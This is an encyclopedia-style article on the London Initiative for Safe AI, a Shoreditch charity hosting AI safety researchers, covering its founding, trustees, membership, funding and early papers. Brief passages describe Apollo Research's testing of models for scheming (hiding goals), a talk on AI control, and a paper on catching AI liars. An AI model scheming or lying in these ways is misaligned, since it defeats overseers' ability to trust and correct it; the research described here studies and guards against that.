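# The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)

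## How LISA was founded and how it is governed

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that runs a shared office and research centre in Shoreditch, just north of the City of London. It opened in September 2023. Small research organisations, training programmes and individual researchers work there, all on AI safety. LISA itself had only five full-time staff in early 2025. It mostly provides desks, meals, events and help with administration.

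AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes policy work as well as technical work, such as testing whether a model can do dangerous things, trying to work out what is going on inside a neural network, and looking for ways to make a system pursue the goals its makers intended, known as alignment. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, describes an emerging field with continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Some researchers concentrate on catastrophes that future systems might cause, while others argue that safety depends as much on the setting in which people use a system as on the system itself. LISA is mainly interested in catastrophic risks, and when it advertised for a chief executive in 2025, it described an interest in "large-scale and catastrophic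 risks from AI" as critical.

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the closest thing LISA has to a parent organisation, is a research training programme that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors. Selected participants can stay on for a further period of funded research, called the MATS extension, which is held partly in London.

### Out of MATS

According to LISA's early fundraising page on Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for money, most of its team had worked for MATS. Mike Brozowski, who became LISA's operations director, had managed the programme's business operations in London after running operations for several financial technology firms. Joe Murray, who became operations lead, had been an operations generalist on the London programme, then called SERI MATS. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, the co-directors of MATS, both came from physics and took unpaid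 seats on LISA's board.

James Fox, who became LISA's research director, was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Oxford on technical AI safety. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind was one of his supervisors. Nina Wolff-Ingham, the office manager, had worked in hospitality and events.

Only Brozowski, Kidd and Smith are described as co-founders in their biographies. But *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, credits the whole team and an advisory board of people from the member organisations with a significant part in the founding. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants funded the first six months. Several of LISA's leaders had already supported AI safety researchers in London, and their new work was similar but served a wider group.

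### The case for London

Fox and colleagues published their argument for London after the centre had opened, in a post that also invited membership applications and offers of support. The post is therefore promotional, though its argument is fairly specific.

Fox and colleagues wrote that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI labs had offices, and they named Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The founders also thought that many researchers and software engineers in London were keen to work on AI safety but would not or could not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture.

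The MATS extension, ARENA (a machine-learning bootcamp for people entering AI safety) and two research programmes, LASR Labs and PIBBSS, all brought regular cohorts to London. The founders attributed this to the city's advantages, particularly immigration rules that they considered more favourable than those in the US. Immigration rules matter to a programme with participants from many countries because it has to meet somewhere they can all enter.

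The case for London also included the British government's work on AI safety. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and set up the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025; AISI refers to both). Rough describes the institute as the first state-sponsored organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest. The centre had opened two months earlier, so the institute can hardly have been a reason for opening in London, although its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was already at work. The founders also reckoned that London's policymakers and researchers were all within 30 minutes of one another, and that visitors from the US or Europe could use the city as a base for seeing both.

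Fox and colleagues knew of no other office in London that hosted only AI safety professionals. The places they compared LISA with included Constellation and FAR Labs, two shared workspaces in Berkeley, California.

### More researchers than jobs

LISA's founders described the route into AI safety research as a pipeline that starts with talented, motivated beginners and ends with researchers producing influential work. They placed the critical bottleneck between the third and fourth phases. They argued that many strong scholars who had finished MATS or a relevant PhD still struggled to find a post in AI safety, because existing organisations and universities offered so few.

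A researcher in that position could carry on alone, but Fox and colleagues thought this a poor option because people working alone get less done and have nobody around to challenge their ideas. The researcher could instead start an organisation, but that meant finding co-founders without a large network, creating a legal body able to receive grants, and attracting speakers and attention while still small and unknown. There were everyday problems too. A researcher might want help installing machine-learning software, or ten minutes of a colleague's time to look for flaws in a new idea, and might not want to discuss sensitive work in an ordinary office among strangers.

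Gathering such people in one office deals directly with much of this. LISA planned to address the legal obstacle by offering fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives and administers grants for a project that has no legal entity of its own. LISA did not yet offer this when the announcement came out.

The people making the argument included the two directors of a programme that added to the surplus. They had watched scholars finish the programme and look for work, which is decent evidence that the problem was real. They also had an obvious interest in those scholars having somewhere to go.

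Fox and colleagues raised some objections themselves, including that the best researchers would all find jobs in industry and leave LISA with the rest. They answered that a safety job in industry counts as a success for a LISA resident, and that many research agendas had no support in industry. The second answer is stronger, because a company hires people to work on the questions it wants answered, and a researcher with a different question has to work somewhere else.

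They also rejected as a misconception the idea that the government's institute made LISA redundant, because AISI concentrates on evaluating frontier models, the most capable ones, whereas LISA would be a place for fundamental research. Rough's briefing supports this description of AISI, whose primary role is to test new models before and after release. The contrast with LISA is less clear, because Apollo Research, one of LISA's first tenants, was a partner of AISI. A clearer difference is that AISI is a state body with its own researchers, whereas LISA provided desks, monitors and lunch to people who worked for other organisations. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, AISI's researchers would also be able to use an expanding £300 million network that includes some of Europe's largest supercomputers.

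A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Fox, Brozowski and colleagues had posted a copy of the announcement, raised a harder objection. The reader pointed out that the chain of steps from an office to safer AI was long, that it could be delayed or fail at many points, and that its last stages all ran through a single channel. The announcement partly addresses this risk by saying that LISA would support a wide range of research agendas, expecting some to fail. This spreads the risk at the start of the chain, where researchers choose what to work on, but does little about the end, where somebody has to put the results to use.

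### A company first, then a charity

The Charity Commission's *Governing document SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, an entry in the public register of the charity regulator for England and Wales, gives the company's date of incorporation as 19 June 2023. The centre opened that September, and the company took its current name, Safe AI London Ltd, on 24 October 2023. The charity's working name is "London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)".

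Endole's company data listing, *Safe Ai London Ltd*, records a private company limited by guarantee, without share capital. Such a company has no shareholders to receive dividends. Its members promise to pay a fixed, usually token, sum towards its debts if it closes. British charities often take this form when they want to rent premises and employ staff in their own name.

LISA was not a registered charity for its first year and a half. On 25 July 2024 the company passed a special resolution, which needs a three-quarters majority, to adopt new articles, the rules by which it runs itself. It then amended those articles, and Companies House registered the amendment on 10 January 2025. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* shows that LISA joined the register of charities on 14 January.

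A charity may spend its money only on its stated purposes, and LISA has two. The first is to educate the public about AI safety by supporting and carrying out research, publishing the useful results and contributing to public debate. The second is to protect people's safety and health by helping to make the development, use, governance and regulation of AI safe.

Neither charitable object mentions an office. In law the building is a means to those objects, and renting out desks is charitable only so far as it serves education, research or public safety. LISA's description of itself has also moved closer to the objects. In the launch announcement, LISA said its mission was to make advanced AI safer by "supporting and empowering individual researchers and small organisations". In a later strategy summary, it gave the mission as advancing AI safety "for the public benefit by supporting education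 and research", which is very close to the wording of the objects. Both documents describe LISA's daily work of housing organisations and programmes in much the same way.

### From Commercial Road to Holywell Row

LISA's first premises were at Techspace, a flexible-office building at 38–40 Commercial Road, on the eastern edge of the City. LISA said in the announcement that it planned to move to a larger office. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fox and colleagues said that it would probably move to the Old Street and Shoreditch area within the coming months. They cited the area's closeness to technology companies' offices at King's Cross and its convenience for trains to Cambridge, Oxford and the continent.

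The centre's working address is now 25 Holywell Row, near Old Street. The Charity Commission's register listed this as the contact address by September 2025, and the February 2025 advertisement for a chief executive gave the job's location as Old Street.

The company is registered at a different address, 24 Old Bond Street in Mayfair. A registered office is where a company receives official post, and research need not take place there. According to Endole, the registered office moved from Commercial Road to Old Bond Street on 27 March 2024, but the researchers may have changed offices on a different date.

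### Trustees and staff

LISA's trustees, who are also the company's directors, control the organisation. Fox, Brozowski (whom the company register lists as Michal Brzozowski) and Smith all resigned as directors on 25 July 2024, the day the company adopted its new articles. Charity law probably explains why Fox and Brozowski left the board. Trustees in England and Wales generally serve unpaid, and a charity needs specific authority to employ one. Both held staff jobs and continued to run the centre after they resigned as directors. This explanation does not cover Smith, whose seat was unpaid.

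In May 2026 the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* listed six trustees. The chair was Charles Ciumei KC, a senior barrister. The others were Ryan Kidd, Adam Gleave, David Norman, Andrew Sutton and Connor Campbell, who had joined on 19 March 2026. Kidd was the only co-founder still serving as a trustee.

Two of the six trustees have close ties to organisations that deal with LISA. Kidd joined the board while co-director of MATS, and the MATS extension was still using the office in early 2025. Gleave is from FAR.AI, the research organisation behind FAR Labs, and LISA's founders had listed FAR.AI among the centres they wanted a stronger partnership with. In a field this small, it would be hard to find trustees who understand the work and have no such ties. The usual safeguard is for trustees to stand aside when the board discusses their own organisation, for instance the terms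 on which MATS uses the building.

Until 2025 Brozowski and Fox led the centre together, one in charge of operations and the other of research. Then, within weeks of registering as a charity, LISA advertised for a chief executive at £95,000 to £125,000, or more for an exceptional candidate. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter explained that LISA had never had a chief executive, and another asked why it now needed one. The reason may be the job's duties, which were to raise money from a wider range of donors, decide among competing ways for LISA to grow, coordinate admissions to the office and answer to the trustees for the charity's finances and risks. LISA also asked for experience of keeping a "non-partisan space for education, debate and research", which suits a charity whose objects extend to the regulation of AI. Applications were due by 24 February,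 though LISA's own page for the post gave the deadline as 28 February.

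## Who works at LISA and how members are chosen

Researchers can join LISA individually or through an organisation or training programme that is already a member. In its early days, LISA offered affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation memberships.

Affiliate members could come to talks, workshops and other events. Visiting members mainly work elsewhere. According to LISA's *Membership overview*, they can use the communal areas, reserve a desk and join the centre's online chat group. Resident members had a long-term desk they could use at any hour. An organisation joins as a single body, and its staff can reserve desks with the same privileges as residents. It can also take a private office, if one is free, and run events or a training programme in the building.

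Under what appear to be newer rules, LISA offers only visiting and organisation membership, so a person applying alone would start as a visitor. This fits the demand Fox expected in 2024, with many applications from researchers in the US or Europe who wanted a short-term base in London, and from British experts who would come in once or twice a week.

Some of the individuals at LISA in 2024 had links with universities, including Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Imperial College London, or with companies, including Anthropic. Others were independent researchers with their own grants. LISA had not yet advertised, and people had heard of it by word of mouth. By early 2025 it hosted individual researchers from more than 50 other organisations and universities.

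### Who decides, and on what grounds

The founders wanted new organisations and residents to share LISA's mission, already be competent researchers and fit in with the culture of the office. LISA would mostly admit residents who had already done good AI safety research or had a convincing reference, and it asked MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors and employers for their opinions. It also looked for "an epistemic attitude of humility and curiosity".

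These tests would keep out most beginners, as the founders intended. They thought the shortage was of places for people who had finished their training, and that support should mostly go to researchers with a mentor, collaborators or an exceptional record. Beginners instead come to LISA through programmes such as ARENA.

Fox, Brozowski and an advisory board were in charge of applications. When LISA announced itself in 2024, the board had five members: Marius Hobbhahn, who led Apollo Research; Jessica Rumbelow, who led Leap Labs; Callum McDougall from ARENA; Henry Sleight from MATS; and Jamie Bernardi. LISA described all five as the leads of its member organisations.

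Asking tenants for their judgement makes sense. Fox and colleagues called AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have no agreed framework. In such a field, a degree or a list of publications is a weaker guide than usual to whether a project deserves a desk. LISA's small staff could not have been expert in every kind of research that applicants proposed, and the board gave them several more people who did or taught this work.

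The drawback is that tenants were choosing their neighbours. A tenant has reasons to prefer someone it might hire or write a paper with, and to be less welcoming to an organisation that would compete for the same staff and grants. People who came up through MATS or ARENA may also think most highly of the kind of research done there. The board members vetting applicants were also the customers LISA most needed to keep, and LISA met them frequently to make sure that tenants felt heard and that LISA was "the most attractive home for them".

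LISA's answer was to support a wide range of research agendas and to "guard against groupthink" by encouraging humility and curiosity. This is more an intention than a procedure. The same tenants would help judge whether an applicant was humble and curious, and a test of cultural fit tends to favour people like them. An outside reviewer for disputed applications would have been a stronger safeguard. In practice, the mix of tenants probably helped more, because a company that tests AI models has little reason to keep out a course provider.

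LISA also planned to evaluate residents' impact regularly, to check that the centre was still the best place for their work. It can withdraw membership from anyone "in its complete discretion", including an individual employee of a tenant or an individual participant in a programme. This power matters because organisations and programmes presumably choose their own people, so LISA vets many people in the building only indirectly.

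The advisory board may no longer have the same role. LISA's early 2025 advertisement for a chief executive listed coordinating admissions as one of the duties and did not mention the board.

### Technical and policy members

A reader of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum praised LISA's 70/30 split between technical and non-technical members, but suggested increasing the non-technical share. The reader argued that LISA wanted to reach policymakers, and that legal and political researchers are vital for presenting technical findings to them. The reader hoped that 70/30 would be "a flexible goal rather than a rigid limit".

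Fox replied for LISA, accepting the point about legal and political researchers. He wrote that there was "certainly no rigid split" and that LISA would assess each application against its membership criteria. Fox did not say whether 70/30 had ever been a target or what the actual balance in the office was. The reader had also asked whether researchers could receive visitors, since good rooms for policy meetings are hard to book in London, and Fox confirmed that residents could.

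The criteria don't exclude policy researchers with a good record, but the office seems to have stayed mainly technical. After the move to Old Street, LISA advertised the office to training programmes as a place where participants would be among "motivated, technical AI-safety researchers".

### What members receive

In 2024, Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA already provided residents with desks with monitors, meeting rooms, phone booths, lunches, dinners and snacks. LISA also helped with immigration, accommodation and administration, and ran regular socials. It charged long-term residents varying rates and admitted a limited number of short-term visitors for free.

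LISA offers training programmes much the same, including full workstations with 32-inch monitors, 24-hour access, credits for the meeting rooms and phone booths, a weekly breakfast club and lunchtime talks. Participants can also join groups that discuss new papers.

Fox and colleagues did not say what the immigration help involved. It is probably most useful to individuals and very small organisations, because a larger tenant can handle the main part, UK visa sponsorship, itself, as Apollo does for its recruits.

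Tenants described some of the benefits in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, which dates from around the end of 2023. Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo saved time because LISA organised food and some of the office equipment. BlueDot Impact found extra facilitators in the office at the last minute for workshops with the UK government. LISA used such testimonials in its fundraising, so they were unlikely to contain complaints, but these small practical details are plausible.

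Other services were only plans in 2024. Fox and colleagues listed fiscal sponsorship as "upcoming", along with an employer-of-record service, in which LISA would formally employ people who worked for somebody else. They also wanted to award annual research fellowships to people who had shown evidence of high-impact work, for instance at MATS or during a doctorate. Fellows would have met biweekly with the research director for criticism and advice, and reported on their progress every three months. The fellowships were part of the most expensive of the three budgets that LISA proposed to donors.

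In a job advertisement from early 2025, LISA still described the shared office as its primary project and mentioned neither fiscal sponsorship nor fellowships. The person hired would have managed these programmes, so LISA would probably have mentioned either one if it had already been running.

### Events in 2026

By 2024 LISA had hosted talks by well-known AI safety researchers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Its spring 2026 calendar still listed technical talks, including one by Tyler Tracy on automating research into AI control, the study of how to stop a model from doing harm even if it is trying to.

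Many of the other events were for people outside the field, or outside research. LISA's *Fireside chat with Will MacAskill* had 127 sign-ups. MacAskill is a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Shakeel Hashim, who edits *Transformer*, a publication about the politics of AI, interviewed him after the movement's London conference in May.

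LISA also hosted two hackathons with BlueDot, one on making content about AI risk. The other was advertised in BlueDot Impact's *Hackathon* as a day for people without technical skills who wanted to move into AI safety and felt that everyone else was ahead of them. Teams chose a suggested project or invented their own, could get help at an afternoon clinic, and showed their work over dinner. The top three teams won £1,000, £750 and £500. A separate £500 in prizes was available to people who preferred to work through a bingo card of smaller tasks.

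On 9 May LISA began the *Saturday AI Safety Studio*, a longer course for the same sort of newcomer. It was for people three to eight years into a career in fields such as consulting, marketing or policy, who could try out the work on Saturdays without leaving their jobs. They worked in small groups, with mentors, on real problems from AI safety organisations, such as hiring or programme design. LISA interviewed shortlisted applicants for 15 minutes and took 15 people per cohort. It also ran an evening mixer, *How can I make AI go well?*, which gave priority to professionals who did not yet work in AI safety.

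The argument behind the Studio was that "AI safety cannot scale with technical talent alone". The reader who wanted more than 30% of places for non-technical people had made a similar point two years earlier. But LISA has acted on this argument mainly through events, and taking part in one does not make someone a member.

Some events were for people already in the field. Sixty-one people came to LISA's *Dine & Align*, a dinner for 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes, ERA and AIxBiosecurity, and people from the London network. LISA asked guests about their projects beforehand and used the answers to plan the seating.

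### The resident organisations

In the 2024 announcement, LISA named Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact as organisations in its office. The early 2025 job advertisement named only Apollo and BlueDot. Both lists gave examples, so Leap Labs had not necessarily left.

**Apollo Research** tests AI models for scheming, in which a model appears to have the goals its makers intended but has others and can hide them. It tests models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before their release. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo's first priority is now to understand whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, because tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo also makes software that monitors AI coding agents.

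Apollo and LISA were still in the same building in early 2026. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), a job advertisement open until the end of October 2025, says the office is in a building shared with LISA. So does Apollo's *Principal Security Engineer*, from around March 2026. Neither makes clear whether Apollo rents its space through LISA or is simply a neighbour. Apollo's more recent *Careers at Apollo* says that most of the company's staff work in London or San Francisco, but it does not name the London building. Apollo is therefore still in London and may well still be at Holywell Row.

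Apollo has changed a good deal since it was a small research group at LISA. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that it had raised money from investors. By about May it had around 35 people in London. LISA based its early budget on an office for 120 researchers, and Apollo would take up more than a quarter of an office that size. If Apollo is still a tenant, its new status also makes the terms of its tenancy more important, because a charity can house a company but cannot exist to benefit the company's investors.

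**BlueDot Impact** runs courses for people who want to work on AI safety. It had over 2,000 graduates around the end of 2023. Its later job advertisement, *Community & Operations Generalist*, gives a total of over 6,000 people trained since 2022, including those who studied biosecurity.

Most of BlueDot Impact's staff have left LISA or are leaving. BlueDot said in *BlueDot Leaving Party*, an undated invitation to a farewell at Holywell Row, that it was opening an office in San Francisco and that most of the team was going there. It had planned the expansion for the first quarter of 2026. BlueDot had worked from LISA for three years, starting with a handful of people in Moorgate and then moving to Whitechapel and Shoreditch. LISA's founders had presented London as a place for people who could not or would not move to California, so losing most of an early tenant's staff to San Francisco is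 a setback for that idea, although the move may have more to do with BlueDot's growth than with London.

**Leap Labs** works on interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network. Around the end of 2023, Rumbelow wrote that the company planned to stay at LISA "for the foreseeable future" and valued the office as a place to exchange ideas and find staff. LISA included Leap Labs in its later strategy summary, but by early 2025 the company was no longer among the tenants LISA chose to name, and it may have left.

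### The training programmes

Programmes stay for only a season, so any list of them can go out of date quickly. In 2024 LISA listed the MATS extension and ARENA, and the LessWrong version of its announcement added LASR Labs and PIBBSS. In early 2025 LISA listed all four, plus Pivotal Research and Catalyze Impact. It is less clear which of the six have used the office in 2026.

The MATS extension was at LISA from the start. Sleight wrote that the MATS 4.1 cohort "would not have been possible without LISA", which had provided crucial infrastructure for the scholars and for the only MATS team member in London. Scholars told MATS they got more done in the office, and several began projects with LISA members they had not worked closely with before.

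ARENA, the machine-learning bootcamp, held its second round in the same offices as an earlier MATS group. The third round was planned for LISA in January and February 2024 with money from Open Philanthropy, and nearly 400 people applied. Fox later posted the announcement of a sixth round, which was to last four to five weeks.

LASR Labs puts its participants into small teams that each write a research paper under supervision. Pivotal Research runs a research fellowship, which LISA had added to its list by the time of the strategy summary.

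PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers from subjects such as biology and the social sciences and helps them apply what they know to AI. Some people affiliated with it also worked at LISA without being part of a cohort.

Catalyze Impact helps people start new AI safety organisations. It comes closest of the six programmes to the founders' original hope of incubating such organisations, and it may do some of the work LISA had planned to do itself.

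Some participants went on to work for LISA member organisations. Leap Labs' first full-time research hire was an ARENA graduate whom Rumbelow had met in the office, and a MATS 4.1 scholar joined another member organisation. Other residents left for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and various universities.

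## What LISA costs and who pays for it

LISA set out three yearly budgets in its early appeal to donors on Manifund. Basic, at $1.22 million, would cover staff and a minimal office with room for 120 researchers. Core, at $2.28 million, added subsidised space for individual researchers and new organisations. Core + Fellowships, at $3.74 million, added ten research fellowships. LISA pays its bills in pounds and used a rate of $1.27 to the pound, so the budgets were about £960,000, £1.8 million and £2.9 million.

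Divided among 120 places, Basic comes to about $10,200 per researcher a year and Core to $19,000, or more if some desks were empty. LISA offered donors more detail on request but did not publish a breakdown, so it is unclear whether Basic covered all of the rent or left tenants to pay part of it.

LISA expected each fellow to cost about $100,000 a year. Ten fellows would therefore account for about $1 million of the $1.46 million difference between Core and Core + Fellowships. LISA did not explain the other $460,000, which might have been for computing, travel or extra staff.

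If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, a place at LISA adds about 10% to that under Basic and 19% under Core. The office would be worth the money if it made the researcher roughly 10 to 19% more productive than they would be at home. The required gain would be larger for someone living on a small grant and smaller for someone who would otherwise rent a desk elsewhere.

### Grants from Open Philanthropy

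Most of LISA's known grant money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has published four grants to LISA totaling about $3.44 million.

| Date | Amount | Value in dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $237,000 | $237,000 | General support |
| Probably March 2024 | £640,000 over two years | $821,248 | Shared office in London |
| July 2024 | £563,600 | $739,105 | General support |
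| March 2025 | £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | General support |

Open Philanthropy made the first of its four grants two months after the centre opened. Three were for general support, which LISA can spend as it chooses on rent, wages or food. The other, for £640,000, was restricted to a workspace for researchers and other professionals in AI safety. It is the only grant with a stated period, two years, which comes to £320,000 a year. The general support grants could each have been meant to last six months or two years, so LISA's annual spending cannot be calculated from them.

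The four grants together total less than the cost of one year of Core + Fellowships, so Open Philanthropy cannot have paid for the founders' full plan. Its £563,600 grant in July 2024 would not have covered a year of Basic. The much larger grant in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) would have covered a year of Basic but not of Core.

Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists the same grant. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends and presumably paid for this one.

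The March 2025 grant is the latest known. If the two years of office funding started in March 2024, they ended in March 2026. LISA was still running many events in May 2026, so it had presumably found other money by then, perhaps from a renewed grant, desk fees or savings.

### Money from Jaan Tallinn

Lightspeed Grants, which helped pay for LISA's first six months, got most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses panels of advisers to recommend grants. A list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) that covers Lightspeed's grants includes $282,300 for a company called MATS London Ltd, but does not include LISA.

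This was probably LISA under an earlier name. The company behind LISA changed its name in October 2023, and most of its team had worked for MATS. MATS is listed separately, so the grant was not simply for the training programme.

Lightspeed awarded the $282,300 in two parts, $185,300 and then $97,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists $97,000 for MATS London Ltd among its 2023 recommendations. This is evidently the second part of the Lightspeed grant, so adding it to the total would count it twice.

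The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a US charity, was named to receive the money. LISA did not become a registered charity until January 2025. If MATS London Ltd was LISA, LISA began with much the same help it hoped to give other new organisations through fiscal sponsorship.

LISA told donors on Manifund that it was also seeking money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Neither LISA nor Safe AI London appears in the fund's recommendations for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The fund may have turned LISA down, or LISA may not have applied in those years. The fund recommended at least $300,000 in 2025 and $474,000 in 2026 for a similar place, the Singapore AI Safety Hub.

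### What members pay

LISA's other known source of income is its members. Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA charged long-term residents varying rates to cover its costs.

LISA's undated price list, *Hot desk*, gives its standard charges, which include VAT. A hot desk, meaning any available desk, costs £30 a day, £120 a week or £450 a month. A guaranteed place in a private office or dedicated area, which LISA recommends for organisations and training programmes, costs £648 a month, presumably per desk. Meals cost an extra £8.50 each, or £340 a month for lunch and dinner every weekday. A guaranteed desk with lunch and dinner would therefore cost £988 a month.

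Commercial offices in London can cost more than LISA. Level39, a workspace for technology companies in Canary Wharf, advertises private offices at £700 a month per desk plus VAT, or £840 in total (*Book a Trial Day*). LISA's guaranteed desk is 23% cheaper. The comparison is rough because the offices are in different parts of London and offer different things.

LISA's standard price would still not cover the costs in its early budgets. A guaranteed desk brings in £6,480 a year excluding VAT, while each place would cost about £8,000 under Basic and about £15,000 under Core. Even if all 120 places were taken at full price, LISA would receive about £778,000 a year, less than the £960,000 that Basic would cost. Rents and prices may have changed since then, but the gap is large enough that the centre probably still needs donations.

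### The case for a subsidy

LISA also offers lower rates to people who could not otherwise afford to do research there. Fox and colleagues argued that existing institutions were not doing all the AI safety work needed, and that almost every line of research was short of money. They planned to subsidise office costs for individuals and new organisations to give them some financial stability.

A new organisation often has to find an office before it has much to show donors. Four people would pay about £40,000 a year, including VAT, at Level39's advertised price, and about £31,000 at LISA's standard price. Even £31,000 is a lot for a group waiting for its first large grant, so LISA's reduced rates matter more to such a group than the difference between its standard price and a commercial one.

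The argument is weaker for established organisations such as Apollo Research, which now has investors. At the standard price, desks for its roughly 35 people in London would bring LISA about £227,000 a year after VAT. What Apollo pays, if it rents from LISA at all, is not public. A few large tenants paying in full could help keep prices down for newcomers, but LISA would then lose more income when one of them left. Most of BlueDot's staff, for example, have left LISA or are about to.

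### The first accounts

According to Endole, LISA's accounts for its first financial period (June 2023 to the end of June 2024) show assets of £517,020, liabilities of £213,990 and net assets of £303,040. LISA had five employees.

Only £25,770 of the assets was cash in the bank. The rest could have been grants promised but not yet paid, a deposit on an office, equipment or money held in some other form. If LISA was spending at the rate in its Basic budget, the cash would have lasted about ten days. Open Philanthropy's grant of £563,600 came the next month. LISA may have known that June that the grant was coming, so it was not necessarily in difficulty, but it seems to have relied on large payments arriving on time.

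The accounts give no figure for turnover, so they do not show how much of LISA's income came from charging for desks. The accounts for the year to June 2025, which were due at Companies House by 31 March 2026, should give more detail, because LISA became a charity during that year and charitable companies have to report their income and spending.

### Dependence on one funder

If the Lightspeed money is included, the known grants to LISA come to about $3.73 million. Open Philanthropy provided 92% of that. Desk fees reduce LISA's dependence on Open Philanthropy, but perhaps by less than they seem to, because Open Philanthropy has also funded several of the organisations and programmes that used the office.

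Open Philanthropy paid for ARENA's third round, which was planned for LISA. It also gave $732,631 towards the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, whose extension used the London office. Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact*, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions, records a grant to Arcadia Impact, the organisation behind LASR Labs. That grant also covers Safe AI London, a project that belongs to Arcadia and not to LISA, despite the name of LISA's company. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving has also funded BlueDot.

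There is no public figure for how much of this money tenants spent on desks at LISA, but Open Philanthropy's grants sometimes pay for offices. Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative* describes two grants totalling £23,575 that covered a student-founded group's access fees for a shared office in Oxford. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support* describes another set of grants that paid for salaries, office space and computing for research into situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. None of these grants went to LISA, but a tenant with similar funding could spend some of it on rent there.

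The main danger is that LISA could lose grants and income from tenants at the same time. If Coefficient Giving spent less on AI safety in London, it might cut its grants to LISA and to LISA's tenants, who would then have less money for desks. LISA would also find it harder than most landlords to replace tenants, because many of the possible replacements depend on the same donor.

Desk fees are weaker evidence that tenants value the office when a grant covers them. A company paying with its own money presumably thinks the desk is worth the price. A programme whose grant includes a set amount for office space has less reason to look for something cheaper. The fees are still some evidence, since a tenant free to choose its office could spend the same money elsewhere.

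A funder could test this by giving less money to LISA and more to the tenants, who could then decide whether to stay. But somebody would have to sign the lease before knowing how many desks would be taken, and researchers without grants would probably lose their places first. Paying LISA directly is simpler and protects those researchers, though it leaves LISA and its main funder to decide how much office space the field needs.

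The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to the LISA tenants Apollo, MATS, PIBBSS and Catalyze Impact, so some of Tallinn's money may reach LISA through desk fees, even though the fund has not listed a grant to LISA since 2023. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the 2026 round, so their giving is no longer entirely separate.

In 2025 LISA advertised for a chief executive who would find more donors and develop new sources of revenue. It wanted someone with experience of raising money from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, the Foresight Institute, government schemes or similar funders. This list is less varied than it looks, because Longview and Foresight have both received money from Tallinn. Government grants would depend less on LISA's existing donors, as would rent from companies with investors or paying customers.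 But if LISA filled its desks with companies that could afford the full price, it would have less room for the individuals and small groups it was set up to help.

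## What LISA has contributed to research and to London

LISA's founders expected researchers who shared an office to talk to each other and collaborate. This would improve their research and help some of them find jobs in AI safety or start organisations. Better research and more researchers would make advanced AI safer.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good, though it comes from people who liked the office. Hobbhahn wrote in a testimonial for LISA that sharing the office had led to several research collaborations for Apollo. Joseph Miller, an engineer at FAR.AI, told LISA that while visiting he could ask Arthur Conmy questions directly, and he was trying to build on Conmy's paper. The later steps are harder to establish, because talented people also publish papers and find jobs without a shared office.

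### Five papers from 2023

In its appeal to donors, LISA named five recent AI safety papers with authors who worked mainly from its offices. Two are about interpretability.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the model is doing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on a model's internal activity. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each pattern of activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. One feature responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". On average the features were easier to interpret than neurons, but this advantage almost vanished by the last layer. The models were small,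 with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied one small component of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model may predict "love" again. The component finds the earlier "love" and makes a repeat less likely, so "war" becomes more likely. This behaviour accounted for 76.9% of the component's effect. It also helped to explain why a model often recovers when researchers disable one of its parts. Such recovery makes it harder to find out what the disabled part does.

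The other three papers are about detecting models' lies and what models learn from training. *How to Catch an AI Liar* showed that a simple classifier could often detect that a model had lied from the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated follow-up questions. *The Reversal Curse* found that a model trained on "A is B" often could not answer a question that required "B is A". *Taken Out of Context* found that models could learn from a written description how a fictional chatbot behaves, and then behave that way without seeing an example.

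This is a strong list for a new centre, but LISA opened in September 2023 and all five papers came out that month or the next, so the researchers must have done most of the work before it opened. McDougall and Conmy, for example, wrote theirs during the summer 2023 round of MATS, which funded the work, though they also thanked LISA for working space.

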